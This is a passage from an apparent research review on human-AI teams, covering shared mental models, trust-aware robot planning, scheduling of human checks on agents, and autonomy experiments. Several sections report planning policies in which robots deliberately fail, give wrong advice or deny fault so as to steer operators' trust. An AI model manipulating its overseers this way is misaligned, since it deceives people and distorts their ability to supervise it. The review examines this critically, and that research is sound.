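One result fits poorly with the original theory, which predicts that similar and accurate models help most in *action teams*, such as combat crews and surgical teams, whose members must coordinate physical actions quickly. Such models did predict team process better in action teams (a correlation of 0.33) than in decision-making teams such as management groups (0.15). But their correlation with performance was only 0.25 in action teams, compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams, although the project-team figure comes from just three samples. Action teams' results may depend more on luck, equipment and opponents, but the data do not show that shared models help most when teams must coordinate silently.

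Most of this evidence is also correlational. Successful teams may have practised together for longer, and that practice may explain both their similar models and their success. It is mildly reassuring that experiments and other studies found almost the same correlation (0.31 and 0.32) between performance and having similar and accurate models. But experiments that train two people in each other's jobs change their skills as well as how alike they think.

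### When one member is an agent

Replacing the analyst with software changes what there is to measure. Andrews and colleagues describe a team of one person and one agent, each with a model of the task and of the other. They also include the designer, who may have written the agent's entire model of the task and who trains the person to use the agent.

The person's model of the agent has to be accurate because much of what an agent does is fixed. Two people who disagree about what to do when a drone loses its signal can each adjust until they agree. But if the software always sends the drone home, the operator has to learn this, and comparing the operator's model with the software's tests whether the operator is right.

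Agents often have no model of the person they work with. Andrews and colleagues count almost any part of a program that represents the outside world as a task model, so every agent has one, but software built for a single job usually makes no inferences about its user. They review several ways to add such inferences. An agent can estimate workload from how well the operator keeps up with a simple side task. It can infer what the operator believes from what the operator has seen: someone who has not opened an image does not know about the truck in it. It can also learn the operator's goals by observing their choices (*inverse reinforcement learning*). The mental model is whatever lets the agent predict what an overloaded operator will do next, such as confirm flags without looking, rather than the estimate that the operator is overloaded.

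Andrews and colleagues define the shared part of a mental model as whatever leads both the person and the program to the same expectations. By this definition, the two can share a model even if the program has nothing resembling a thought. The definition draws on a 2010 analysis by Catholijn Jonker and colleagues, which compares two models by checking whether they produce the same answers to the same questions. For example, a researcher could ask the operator and the software what drone 3 will do if it loses its signal and who will check the next flag, then compare the answers, even though one comes from memory and the other from a line of code.

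This definition also means that an agent cannot have a shared mental model by itself. Andrews and colleagues criticise some work on robots for treating the shared model as a component inside the machine, without checking it against what the person believes. Some useful knowledge need not be shared. For example, an agent might track the operator's heart rate to decide when to help, without the operator needing to know it.

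In 2022, Andrews and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the mental models of both the person and the AI, and no version of the shared mental model concept for human-AI teams had been quantitatively linked to better performance. They thought an AI could not easily fill in a rating scale or take part in an interview. Language-model agents can now do both, but what an agent writes about its plans may not match what it does, so researchers still need to check its answers against its behaviour.

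### The view that team cognition is interaction

In *Team Cognition as Interaction* (2015), Cooke argues that a team's thinking is an activity that resides in its members' interactions, not in what they know, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team. An operator and an analyst could have identical networks, and so a perfect similarity score, but still fail because the operator never mentions that drone 3 has lost its signal. Cooke, Kiekel and Helm, in *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge*, called existing measures "overly simplistic" and tried out new ones on 11 three-person teams in ten simulated drone missions.

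Researchers who take this view study who tells whom what, and when. If they use a questionnaire, they can have the team answer it together, so that a dominant or silent member influences the answers as they would the work. The approach suits teams that include an AI agent because a log of messages and commands covers both the person and the software, so researchers don't have to infer a mental model for the software. Interaction also explains how a team can handle an event that none of its members had a model for.

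Defenders of shared models can reply that knowledge predicts performance even after researchers account for teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team process and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and that adding team knowledge raised this to 18.4%. The extra 6.8 points suggest that interaction is not all that matters, but they do not prove it. The measure of knowledge included transactive memory, which is partly about how people work together, and if the studies measured interaction poorly, some of its effect would show up as an effect of knowledge. In the flight-combat experiment, by contrast, knowledge explained no differences in performance beyond those explained by teamwork.

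The two views can be combined. One definition of team cognition, quoted in *Team cognition in healthcare simulation*, covers both the processes that build knowledge and the mental representations that result. The operator and the analyst learned what to expect from each other by talking on earlier missions, so the operator could move drone 2 without speaking. A recording of their conversation during the mission would miss these expectations, while a questionnaire given beforehand could not cover what they worked out together after the truck had gone.

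## Mathematical models of when an agent should act, ask or hand over

The rule *p* × *d* × *H* > *c* compares asking with acting for one action at a time, but in longer work each action also affects later ones. If a robot drops a cup, the operator may stop it from carrying anything else that day. If a coding agent makes an unnoticed mistake in step 3, its work in steps 4 to 20 may be useless. Researchers have modelled both problems, and the models are simple enough to work through by hand.

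### Trust as a hidden quantity

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a person and a robot arm clearing a table that held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could either let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The arm could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced people stopped it from reaching the glass because they feared the glass would break.

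The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe a series of choices when something important is hidden from the chooser. Here, the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is hidden from the robot. The robot's planning program keeps a probability for each level of trust. After each reach, it raises the probability of the levels that fit what the person did and lowers the others. "Markov" means that the model uses only the current level of trust, not the history behind it, so two people with a trust of 5 should behave alike even if one of them has just seen a failure. The program searches for the policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with the highest expected total of points, so it may give up points now for a better chance of earning them later.

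To do this, the program needs a formula for how trust changes. If trust is θ before the robot's action, it is on average α × θ + β afterwards, with some random variation. α and β depend on the object and the outcome (the robot succeeds, the robot fails, or the person steps in). For example, if α were 0.7 and β were 0.5 after a failure, a trust of 6 would fall to 4.7, but a trust of 3 only to 2.6. Chen and colleagues estimated the real values from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and answered four questions about their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high.

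The program also needs to predict whether the person will step in. It converts trust into *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The chance that the person leaves the robot alone is then

*S*(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

where *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. *S*(0) is 50%, and larger numbers bring it closer to 100%. Stepping in always scores zero. For the wine glass, a person who thinks success 70% likely expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6 points from leaving the robot alone, and *S*(−0.6) is about 35%. At a belief of 90%, the expected score is 1.8 points and the chance is 86%.

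| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails | Left alone at a belief of 70% | Left alone at a belief of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | +1 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 55% | 80% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 35% | 86% |

Trust affects the person's decision to step in most when the robot handles the glass, so that decision is also the best evidence of how much they trust it. Suppose the program starts by giving the two beliefs in the table equal probability. The probability of the higher belief rises to 71% if the person leaves the robot alone with the glass and falls to 18% if they step in. Leaving the robot alone with a bottle raises it only to 52%.

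Under this formula, even someone certain that the robot will succeed takes a bottle away from it 27% of the time, because one point is a small incentive. If every score were ten times larger, the sensible choice would be the same, but the 35% for the glass would drop to about 0.2%. The size of the points, which Chen and colleagues chose, therefore determines how consistently people in the model act on their beliefs.

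A robot that never fails should start with the bottles. It has to move them anyway, people rarely mind, and each success raises trust. If the person's belief has risen from 70% to 90% by the time the robot reaches for the glass, the attempt earns an average of 2.6 points instead of 1.1.

Adding trust barely improved the model's fit to the online data. Log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the choices people made, and values closer to zero are better. It was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 for a version in which belief in the robot never changed. The version with trust also has at least three more adjustable numbers, because it sets the person's belief with two per object instead of one. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for this, deducts one unit for each extra number, which would cancel nearly all of the gain.

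Chen and colleagues then tested the policy on 201 people online and on 20 people who worked with a real robot arm. The robot always succeeded. About half of each group got the trust-based policy, which left the glass until last. The rest got a policy that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. Teams with the trust-based policy scored significantly higher in both tests because people stepped in less often. Online, interventions fell by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With the real arm, they fell by 71% for the glass, and nobody stepped in for the can.

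These results do not show that a robot needs to track trust. Neither test included a robot with a fixed rule of moving cheap objects first, which would have used much the same order. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever people let it finish.

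### The robot that fails on purpose

In those tests, stepping in was always a mistake. Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time, when people should step in. They allowed it to fail deliberately with any object and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. In the resulting policy, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot moves on to the glass. If the person doesn't step in, the robot fails with the bottles on purpose, so the person is likely to stop it by the time it reaches for the glass.

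The result depends on the bottles being worth few points. Leaving the robot alone with the glass now loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9). Deliberately failing with three bottles gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points more likely to step in than three successes would. At the original value of one point per bottle, the difference would have to be 38 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. These figures were only calculated, and no participants worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

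An obvious objection is that the robot manipulates its operator by creating false evidence. The person learns that the robot is bad with bottles, when it is actually bad with glasses. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific to each function, and this policy makes it less specific. The policy works in the model only because a single number represents trust in everything the robot does, a simplification that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If drone software deliberately botched an easy landing, its operator might take over landings it handles well, possibly for months.

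Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, so the policy probably depends on nobody finding out. Its defenders could answer that the person wants the glass to survive too, and that flight instructors also stage failures, but trainee pilots know that instructors do this and have agreed to it.

Other models also produce manipulation that nobody programmed. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. When the program assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy at low trust was to give the wrong advice and let trust fall further. The manipulation disappeared when the program assumed that a distrustful person ignores the advice and decides alone. A bonus for advice that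 turned out to be right also mostly prevented the manipulation, but it lowered the average score from −768 to −833 when an accurate robot advised a contrarian who started out distrustful.

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found the same deception in a simulated card game, and a similar drop in performance when it was suppressed. When trust was low, a policy trained only to win led the robot's teammate to the right decision 73% of the time, compared with 42% for a policy that also protected trust. Yu and colleagues argue that trust will collapse once people discover the deception. That is plausible, but their simulation included no real people, so it could not test the claim.

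A few experiments have exposed people to such behaviour. In Losey and Sadigh (2019), *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, ten volunteers each worked with a virtual robot to keep a pendulum upright. In some trials, the robot began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that the person would do more of the work. People did more, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. They wrongly concluded that keeping it upright was not the robot's goal, yet they felt they understood this robot about as well as an honest one. This counts against the idea that operators would notice such behaviour.

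When people do notice, they seem to trust the robot less. Participants in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) found a robot that playfully tricked them while handing them an object more fun and slightly more competent than one that simply handed it over, but less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly merged into their lane. They gave a median trust rating of 5 out of 7 to a predictable car that tended to give way, but 2 to a car that kept them guessing so that they would yield. A car that switched between the two styles scored 3 and made drivers yield about as much as the unpredictable one. The participants were other road users with reasons to compete with the car, so an operator might react differently.

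A program can also manipulate people through its messages. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model with two trust levels, high and low, to data from 16 people who could let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. After a failed delivery, the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
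|---|---|---|
| Denial of fault | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A planner that used these numbers to keep trust high would have the robot deny fault whenever trust was already high and give a long explanation when trust was low. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but someone would have to add that advice to the planner as a constraint. The study had 16 participants, so the ranking could easily change in a larger one.

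### Asking as an alternative

Chen's robot could not speak, so the model did not include asking. If the robot could ask the person to take the glass, and the person agreed, the team would lose nothing on the glass and could earn up to 2.9 points on the other objects. Deliberate failure was the best option in the model only because the robot could not make this honest request.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) included the option of a handover. A person supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves, and the robot could either try by itself or ask the person to take the controls. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when its path was clear and 75% of the time when there were obstacles. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure and gained 1 when the robot asked for help. It scored nothing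 if the person interrupted without being asked. Data from 33 students suggested that, when there were obstacles, people let the robot continue 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% of the time if it was low.

Under the best policy, the robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same threshold. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking is worth 1 point, so trying is better when the person is at least 80% likely to allow it. The estimated chance that the person allows it is 94% when trust is high and 43% otherwise, so the overall chance reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. The robot therefore uses its estimate of trust mainly to predict interruptions, and planning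 ahead to change trust adds little.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both this policy and one that ignored trust and never asked. The median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with the other. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the person does the same work after a request as after an interruption but earns a point only after a request. Asking about a hard object may also repair trust. In the model, the estimated chance that it moves trust from low to high was 13%, but the standard error was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) extended the approach to people who were also tracking a target. People were more likely to interrupt on hard objects when both their trust and their engagement were low, and the new policy beat a baseline for most participants.

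This robot does more on its own when people trust it more, the same arrangement that looked dangerous in the drone mission at dusk. It is safe here because the designers knew the robot's success rate and kept it constant. If the rate on hard objects fell to 50%, an attempt would lose half a point on average, and the robot should always ask. But the program would still act without asking when trust was high, until someone gave it the new rate.

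### When to check a long task

The other model leaves out trust and considers only time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, wanted to know how often an agent should pause for a check while it works through a long task such as shopping or editing a picture. Most commercial agents they tried let the user check only at the end. They watched eight people supervise such agents and saw the same cycle in most trials:

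1. **Confirm.** The user compares the current result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, the user goes back to the last point known to be right and inspects each step until the first error appears.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes equally long, the expected time from there to a correct finish is

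*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*diagnose + *t*correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all later checks *j*, so it is the expected time if the remaining checks come at the best points. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. Every check takes the user some time to confirm. If nothing is wrong, the work continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects the steps up to *m*, the agent redoes the steps from *m* onwards, and the task continues from the last correct step. A program can find the best places for checks by working backwards from the end of the task.

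For example, an agent might edit a photo in two steps, each taking a minute and succeeding 80% of the time. The user needs 10 seconds to confirm a result and 5 seconds to inspect a step. We can leave out the time spent explaining the correction, as Zhou and colleagues do in their program, because someone has to fix every error no matter when the checks happen.

With a check after each step, the last step takes *V*(1) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + *V*(1)) seconds. *V*(1) appears on both sides because the repeated step can fail again. The solution is 28.75 seconds, so the two steps together take 57.5 seconds on top of the agent's first run. With a single check at the end, the total is *V*(0) = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + *V*(0)) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75), or 63.5 seconds, where 0.16 is the chance that the first step is right and the second wrong. The middle check therefore saves 6 seconds. If each step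 is right 95% of the time, the totals are 27.9 seconds with the middle check and 21.3 without it, so a single check at the end is faster. The two plans take equally long when each step is right about 86.5% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every type of task both with intermediate checks and with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The average confirmation also took 38% less time when users had only a few recent steps to consider.

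The benefit came almost entirely from early errors. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was near the end. Each paired trial also contained a planted error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real tasks would finish without an error, and the extra checks would only lengthen those tasks. The average saving in ordinary use would probably have been smaller than 13.54%, even with the agents of the time.

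### Fewer errors, fewer checks

Those success rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step was right 87.5% to 93% of the time. This was in line with benchmarks on which agents built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the best schedule under the same mathematical model now has fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when steps were right 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

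When errors are rare, the formula for *T* is close to a simpler rule. If *q* is the chance of an error in each step, the best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of 2 × *t*confirm ÷ (*q* × (*t*diagnose + *t*redo)). A longer interval saves confirmations, but each error then costs more, since on average the user inspects half the interval and the agent redoes half. With the times from the image-editing simulation (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one), the rule gives these intervals:

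| Chance of an error per step | Steps between checks | Chance that a check finds something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 34% |
| 1% | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 4% |

When errors become a hundred times rarer, the interval between checks grows only about tenfold. The user still checks fairly often but finds something wrong at one check in 26 instead of one in three. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that people will look less carefully when they find errors so rarely, and the model has no term for that.

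The exact placement of checks seems to matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checks at random steps, and the best random schedule was only slightly slower. An agent that pauses for a check every ten steps may therefore do almost as well as one with an optimised schedule, unless errors cluster. When four steps in the middle of a simulated task were right only 75% of the time, the best schedule put more of its checks there.

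The model counts only time and covers only steps that the agent can redo, so it doesn't apply to actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. These checks have to come before the action, as approval prompts, so the ask-or-act rule is a better guide than the schedule.

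### What the models assume about people

In the trust models, "trust" is a hidden variable that helps predict when people step in. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava found that their estimate of this variable rose with people's own ratings of their trust, which is some reason to call it trust. But stated trust did not predict how much Army aviators used their automation, so the link may not hold for trained people under a heavy workload. A planner could work without labeling the variable "trust", because it needs only a good forecast of what the operator will do.

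Researchers also disagree about how trust changes. In Chen's formula, a failure has the same effect on a given level of trust in the first hour as in the tenth year. Guo and colleagues instead keep a running count of good and bad experiences, in which a failure counts twice as much as a success. Expected trust is the good count divided by the total. A failure that adds 20 to the bad count lowers expected trust from 67% to 59% when the counts are 100 good and 50 bad, but only to 66% when they are 1,000 and 500. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) bases its model on memory. A simulated person decides whether to use an automated aid in a drone display by recalling similar past cases. The model's internal estimate of the aid's reliability resembled people's ratings.

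Choosing the wrong model of the operator can worsen results. In Guo's simulations with an accurate robot and a distrustful person, the average score was −711 when the program correctly assumed that the person would ignore its advice, and −809 when it wrongly assumed that the person would do the opposite of what it advised. The reverse mistake lowered the score slightly more. When people started out trusting the robot, the wrong assumption made little difference. So the models are least dependable with distrustful operators, the people a trust-based policy is most meant to help.

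Zhou's model assumes that users notice every error when they check, but in Zhou's own preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Suppose that in the two-step photo example, the user sometimes misses a first-step error at the middle check but always catches it at the end. Each miss then adds 70 seconds, for one more confirmation and another minute of redoing. At a success rate of 80% per step, the middle check saves time only if the user catches at least two-thirds of the errors there. An experiment would be needed to show whether real users catch that many.

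## Experiments that vary the agent's autonomy

Experiments can test the models' assumptions. Researchers keep the task the same, change how much the agent does or who decides when it takes over, and record what people do. Two recent studies from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested trained aviators, who are much rarer in this research than students and online volunteers.

### Forced and voluntary handovers

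In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four jobs at once on a desktop simulator. The aviators put out warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software could take over any of these jobs and do it about as well as a novice.

The software followed the adaptive loop, but it estimated workload with a computer model instead of body signals. Vogl and colleagues considered it technically infeasible for now to turn noisy body signals into decisions about automation, so their model gave every combination of tasks a workload score. Because the software had the session's script, it could also project the score five seconds ahead, which no real cockpit system could do so reliably.

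When the estimated workload crossed an upper limit, the software picked the job whose removal would help most. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, it took over that job (a forced handover), and the aviator could not switch anything on or off. In the other two, it suggested the handover by turning a switch red, and the aviator decided (a voluntary handover). When the estimated workload fell below a lower limit, the software gave a job back or suggested doing so. In half of the sessions, a transparent display showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decision rules. In the other half, the aviator saw only the switches.

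Vogl and colleagues combined their many measures into three sets and calculated an effect size, η² (eta squared), for each. Eta squared is roughly the share of variation a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Set of measures | Display | Handover method | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35* | 0.07 | 0.29* |
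| Situation awareness | 0.29* | 0.58* | 0.24* |
| Trust | 0.11 | 0.34* | 0.10 |

They concluded that transparent displays raised workload and that voluntary handovers protected situation awareness and improved trust calibration. They recommended hiding the panel by default and letting pilots decide on each handover. But η² measures the size of a difference, not its direction, and some of the averages for each kind of session don't fit these conclusions.

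| Average | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload after the session (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio score (higher is better) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Perception questions (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension questions (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
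| Projection questions (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators reported almost the same workload with both displays. They multitasked better with the transparent one and scored slightly better on the warning lights, the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores before the analysis, so that a high number always meant high workload, and they may later have read the reversed scores as the originals. They also write that hiding the panel improved projection, but the averages show much better projection with the transparent display. Only comprehension was better with the panel hidden. Unless the table of averages is mislabelled, the study does not show that transparency raised workload, and it is a weak reason to hide an agent's state from a pilot.

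The evidence on voluntary handovers is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and the radio score averaged 69 against 44. One comprehension question asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round. Someone who has just pressed the switch will naturally remember this, so part of the gain may be memory of their own actions. That memory is still useful, because a pilot needs to know which jobs the software is doing. However, the aviators did somewhat less well on perception questions about the current state of the display when they made the handovers themselves.

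The evidence on trust comes mostly from eye tracking. While the software balanced the fuel, aviators looked at that task about half as much after voluntary handovers as after forced ones. No other individual trust measure differed significantly, and trust ratings barely changed. Vogl and colleagues interpret the reduced checking as better-calibrated trust. But the software was about 80% reliable in every session, so the experiment couldn't show whether trust changed with the software's reliability. Because the software made frequent errors, the reduced checking might equally be overreliance.

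### Trust scores and actual use

Ranes and colleagues used a version of the same simulator for their experiment with 17 aviators, in which trust ratings did not predict how much the aviators used automation. The aviators handed over some tasks much more often than others. Across 68 trials, they handed over the fuel task on their own initiative in 59 and the tracking task in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. Fuel and tracking need constant small corrections, which are tedious to make while doing something else.

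When the software prompted an aviator whose performance had dropped, the average workload rating was 20.8 if the aviator followed the prompt and 15.9 if not. Automation that aviators switched on unprompted also contributed more to their total use than automation they accepted from a prompt. This fits the results on voluntary handovers, although here too the aviators may simply have handed over the jobs they most wanted to be rid of.

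Aviators who scored higher on the questionnaire about general trust in automation also gave this automation higher ratings on the trust questionnaire after each trial.

Suppose a designer gives the drone software more autonomy whenever the operator's trust rating passes 5 out of 7. If drone operators resemble these aviators, the rating would be of little use in predicting which tasks an operator wants to hand over, or when. An operator with a rating of 3 might badly want help with the routes during a storm, while one with a rating of 6 might want to keep handling the radio. The task and the current workload would better predict what help the operator will accept.

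Recording how much the operator uses the automation, instead of giving the questionnaire, would not solve the problem. The aviators used 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally, perhaps because both seemed good enough or because five minutes was too short to notice the difference. Software that raised its autonomy in response to heavy use would therefore have raised it about equally in both cases, although the 70% reliable automation made three times as many errors. Deciding whether an agent can safely do more requires measuring its errors separately.

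The finding is a reason to check that a trust questionnaire predicts something before letting it control an agent's autonomy. The study is too small to show that trust has no influence on use, particularly over months or when an operator decides whether to adopt a system at all.

### The option to switch

If operators do better when they decide on each handover, they might also do better when they choose the level of autonomy. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, tested this in two online experiments, one with 93 novices and one with 126 air traffic controllers. Everyone did two tasks at once. Some people had automation that only supplied information, some had automation that supported the decision, and some could switch between the two.

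Participants rarely switched autonomy levels, but those who could switch felt more autonomous, were highly satisfied and viewed their own role more positively, with no worse performance or workload. The results were similar for novices and controllers. Because participants switched so little, the benefit must have come mainly from having the option, and the results don't show whether operators pick the right level at the right time. They are a good argument for adaptable autonomy as a way to make jobs more bearable, which matters to people who will do them for decades.

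Rieth told Aviation Today in *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) that people are more likely to lose their sense of autonomy and competence when automation goes from providing information to making decisions. An adaptable system lets them switch the automation back to providing information. The article also presents adaptable automation as a way to counter skill loss, but a controller who never switches back gets no extra practice.

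Designers are planning systems for air traffic controllers that have more than two autonomy settings. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes one with three. In the first, the software only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In the third, it starts an action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The designers held workshops with expert controllers to find out what they would accept, such as which tasks the software may take on and how early it should announce a change. Workshops are a sensible way to learn that, but they can't show whether a busy controller would veto a bad action.

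### Approving before or correcting afterwards

An experiment with four simulated drones comes closer to answering that. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), 41 people, most of whom had never flown a drone, searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found. Each participant completed one five-minute mission under each of four arrangements for labelling the photographs as friendly, enemy or not a target:

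- **Manual.** The participant chose every label.
- **Advice.** The software suggested a label, and the participant selected one from a menu.
- **Consent.** The software had already selected the label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto.** The software labelled and filed the photograph, and the participant could open the file and change it.

The name "veto" is a little misleading, because this arrangement is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale (the agent acts, then informs the human) than to level 6 (the agent waits briefly for a veto before acting).

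With consent and veto, people produced more correct labels and had less stress and workload than with manual labelling or advice. The level of autonomy accounted for about 13% of the variation in correct labels, 12% in workload and 21% in stress. Advice was no better than manual labelling on any of the three. This is surprising because advice and consent gave people the same information, and consent only added a preselected menu entry and changed the wording slightly. Several participants said that with advice they still had to do the whole job. A suggestion saves little work if people have to look at the picture anyway, whereas they can accept a preselected answer with one click.

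In each mission, the software overlooked two targets and, except under manual labelling, mislabelled two of those it found. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels as the software's autonomy rose, and the fewest under veto. They also found the fewest overlooked targets under veto. Participants knew that the software would be wrong about one time in ten, so ignorance of its error rate doesn't explain these results.

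The good overall score under veto is therefore weak evidence of how well people supervised. The software found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly, so a participant who did nothing for five minutes would have finished with 22 correct labels, compared with none under manual labelling. Veto and consent had similar total accuracy, but a designer worried about the two mislabelled soldiers would prefer consent.

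The experiment also measured whether participants chose a route free of enemies. Of the 41 participants, four chose wrongly under manual labelling, none under advice, one under consent and two under veto. These errors are too few to rank the arrangements. Participants rated consent the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by manual and veto at 3.7 each and advice at 3.3.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. The researchers had excluded six people with extreme scores on trust or on a behavioural sign of distrust, which may have made a difference harder to find. The drones were also equally reliable throughout, so there was no obvious reason for trust in them to change. People caught the errors more often in some arrangements than in others, again without a matching difference in how much they said they trusted the agent.

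### Asking only when there is a risk

Experimenters can vary a language-model agent's autonomy from one sentence to the next. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 Americans use an agent that took part in a group chat on their behalf, either with colleagues or with relatives planning a trip. The other members were scripted agents. Beforehand, participants gave real personal information and marked what they would not want the others to know. The agent then had access to all of it, only the harmless part, or none.

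Some participants had to approve every message, while others could only watch as the agent sent everything. In the third arrangement, *risk-contingent autonomy*, the agent sent ordinary messages itself but asked for approval when a second language model detected something sensitive.

People with the risk-contingent agent worried less about privacy than people who approved everything (by an estimated 0.79 points on the rating scale) and trusted the agent more (by 0.49 points). They also felt more in control (by 0.48 points), although they controlled fewer messages. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from approving everything on privacy concern, trust or willingness to use the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while a request at a risky moment feels like a real decision. The greater feeling of control resembles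 the result for controllers, who felt more autonomous with a switch that they hardly used.

It is less clear whether people also supervised better. Afterwards, 68% of those with the risk-contingent agent correctly recognised whether it had leaked private information, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who only watched. Zhang and colleagues count this as a benefit of risk-contingent autonomy. But with about 150 people per arrangement, chance alone could easily produce even the ten-point gap between 68% and 58%.

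The second model, GPT-4o, also missed leaks. In 2,250 messages, it raised only three false alarms but overlooked 61 disclosures, about 16% of the total. A risk-contingent agent sends those messages without asking. As a rough illustration, suppose that people stop a leak as often as they recognised one afterwards. If the detector catches 84% of leaks and people stop 68% of those, 57% of leaks are prevented. If people had to approve every message, they would prevent 62%. The risk-contingent agent would then be slightly less safe, even though it would feel safer to people.

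Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models on the same messages. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash caught about 96% of the disclosures but raised more false alarms. With that detector, the risk-contingent agent in the same illustration would prevent 65% of leaks. Whether an agent should decide when to ask therefore depends heavily on how well it recognises risk, which designers can measure before release without asking people about trust.

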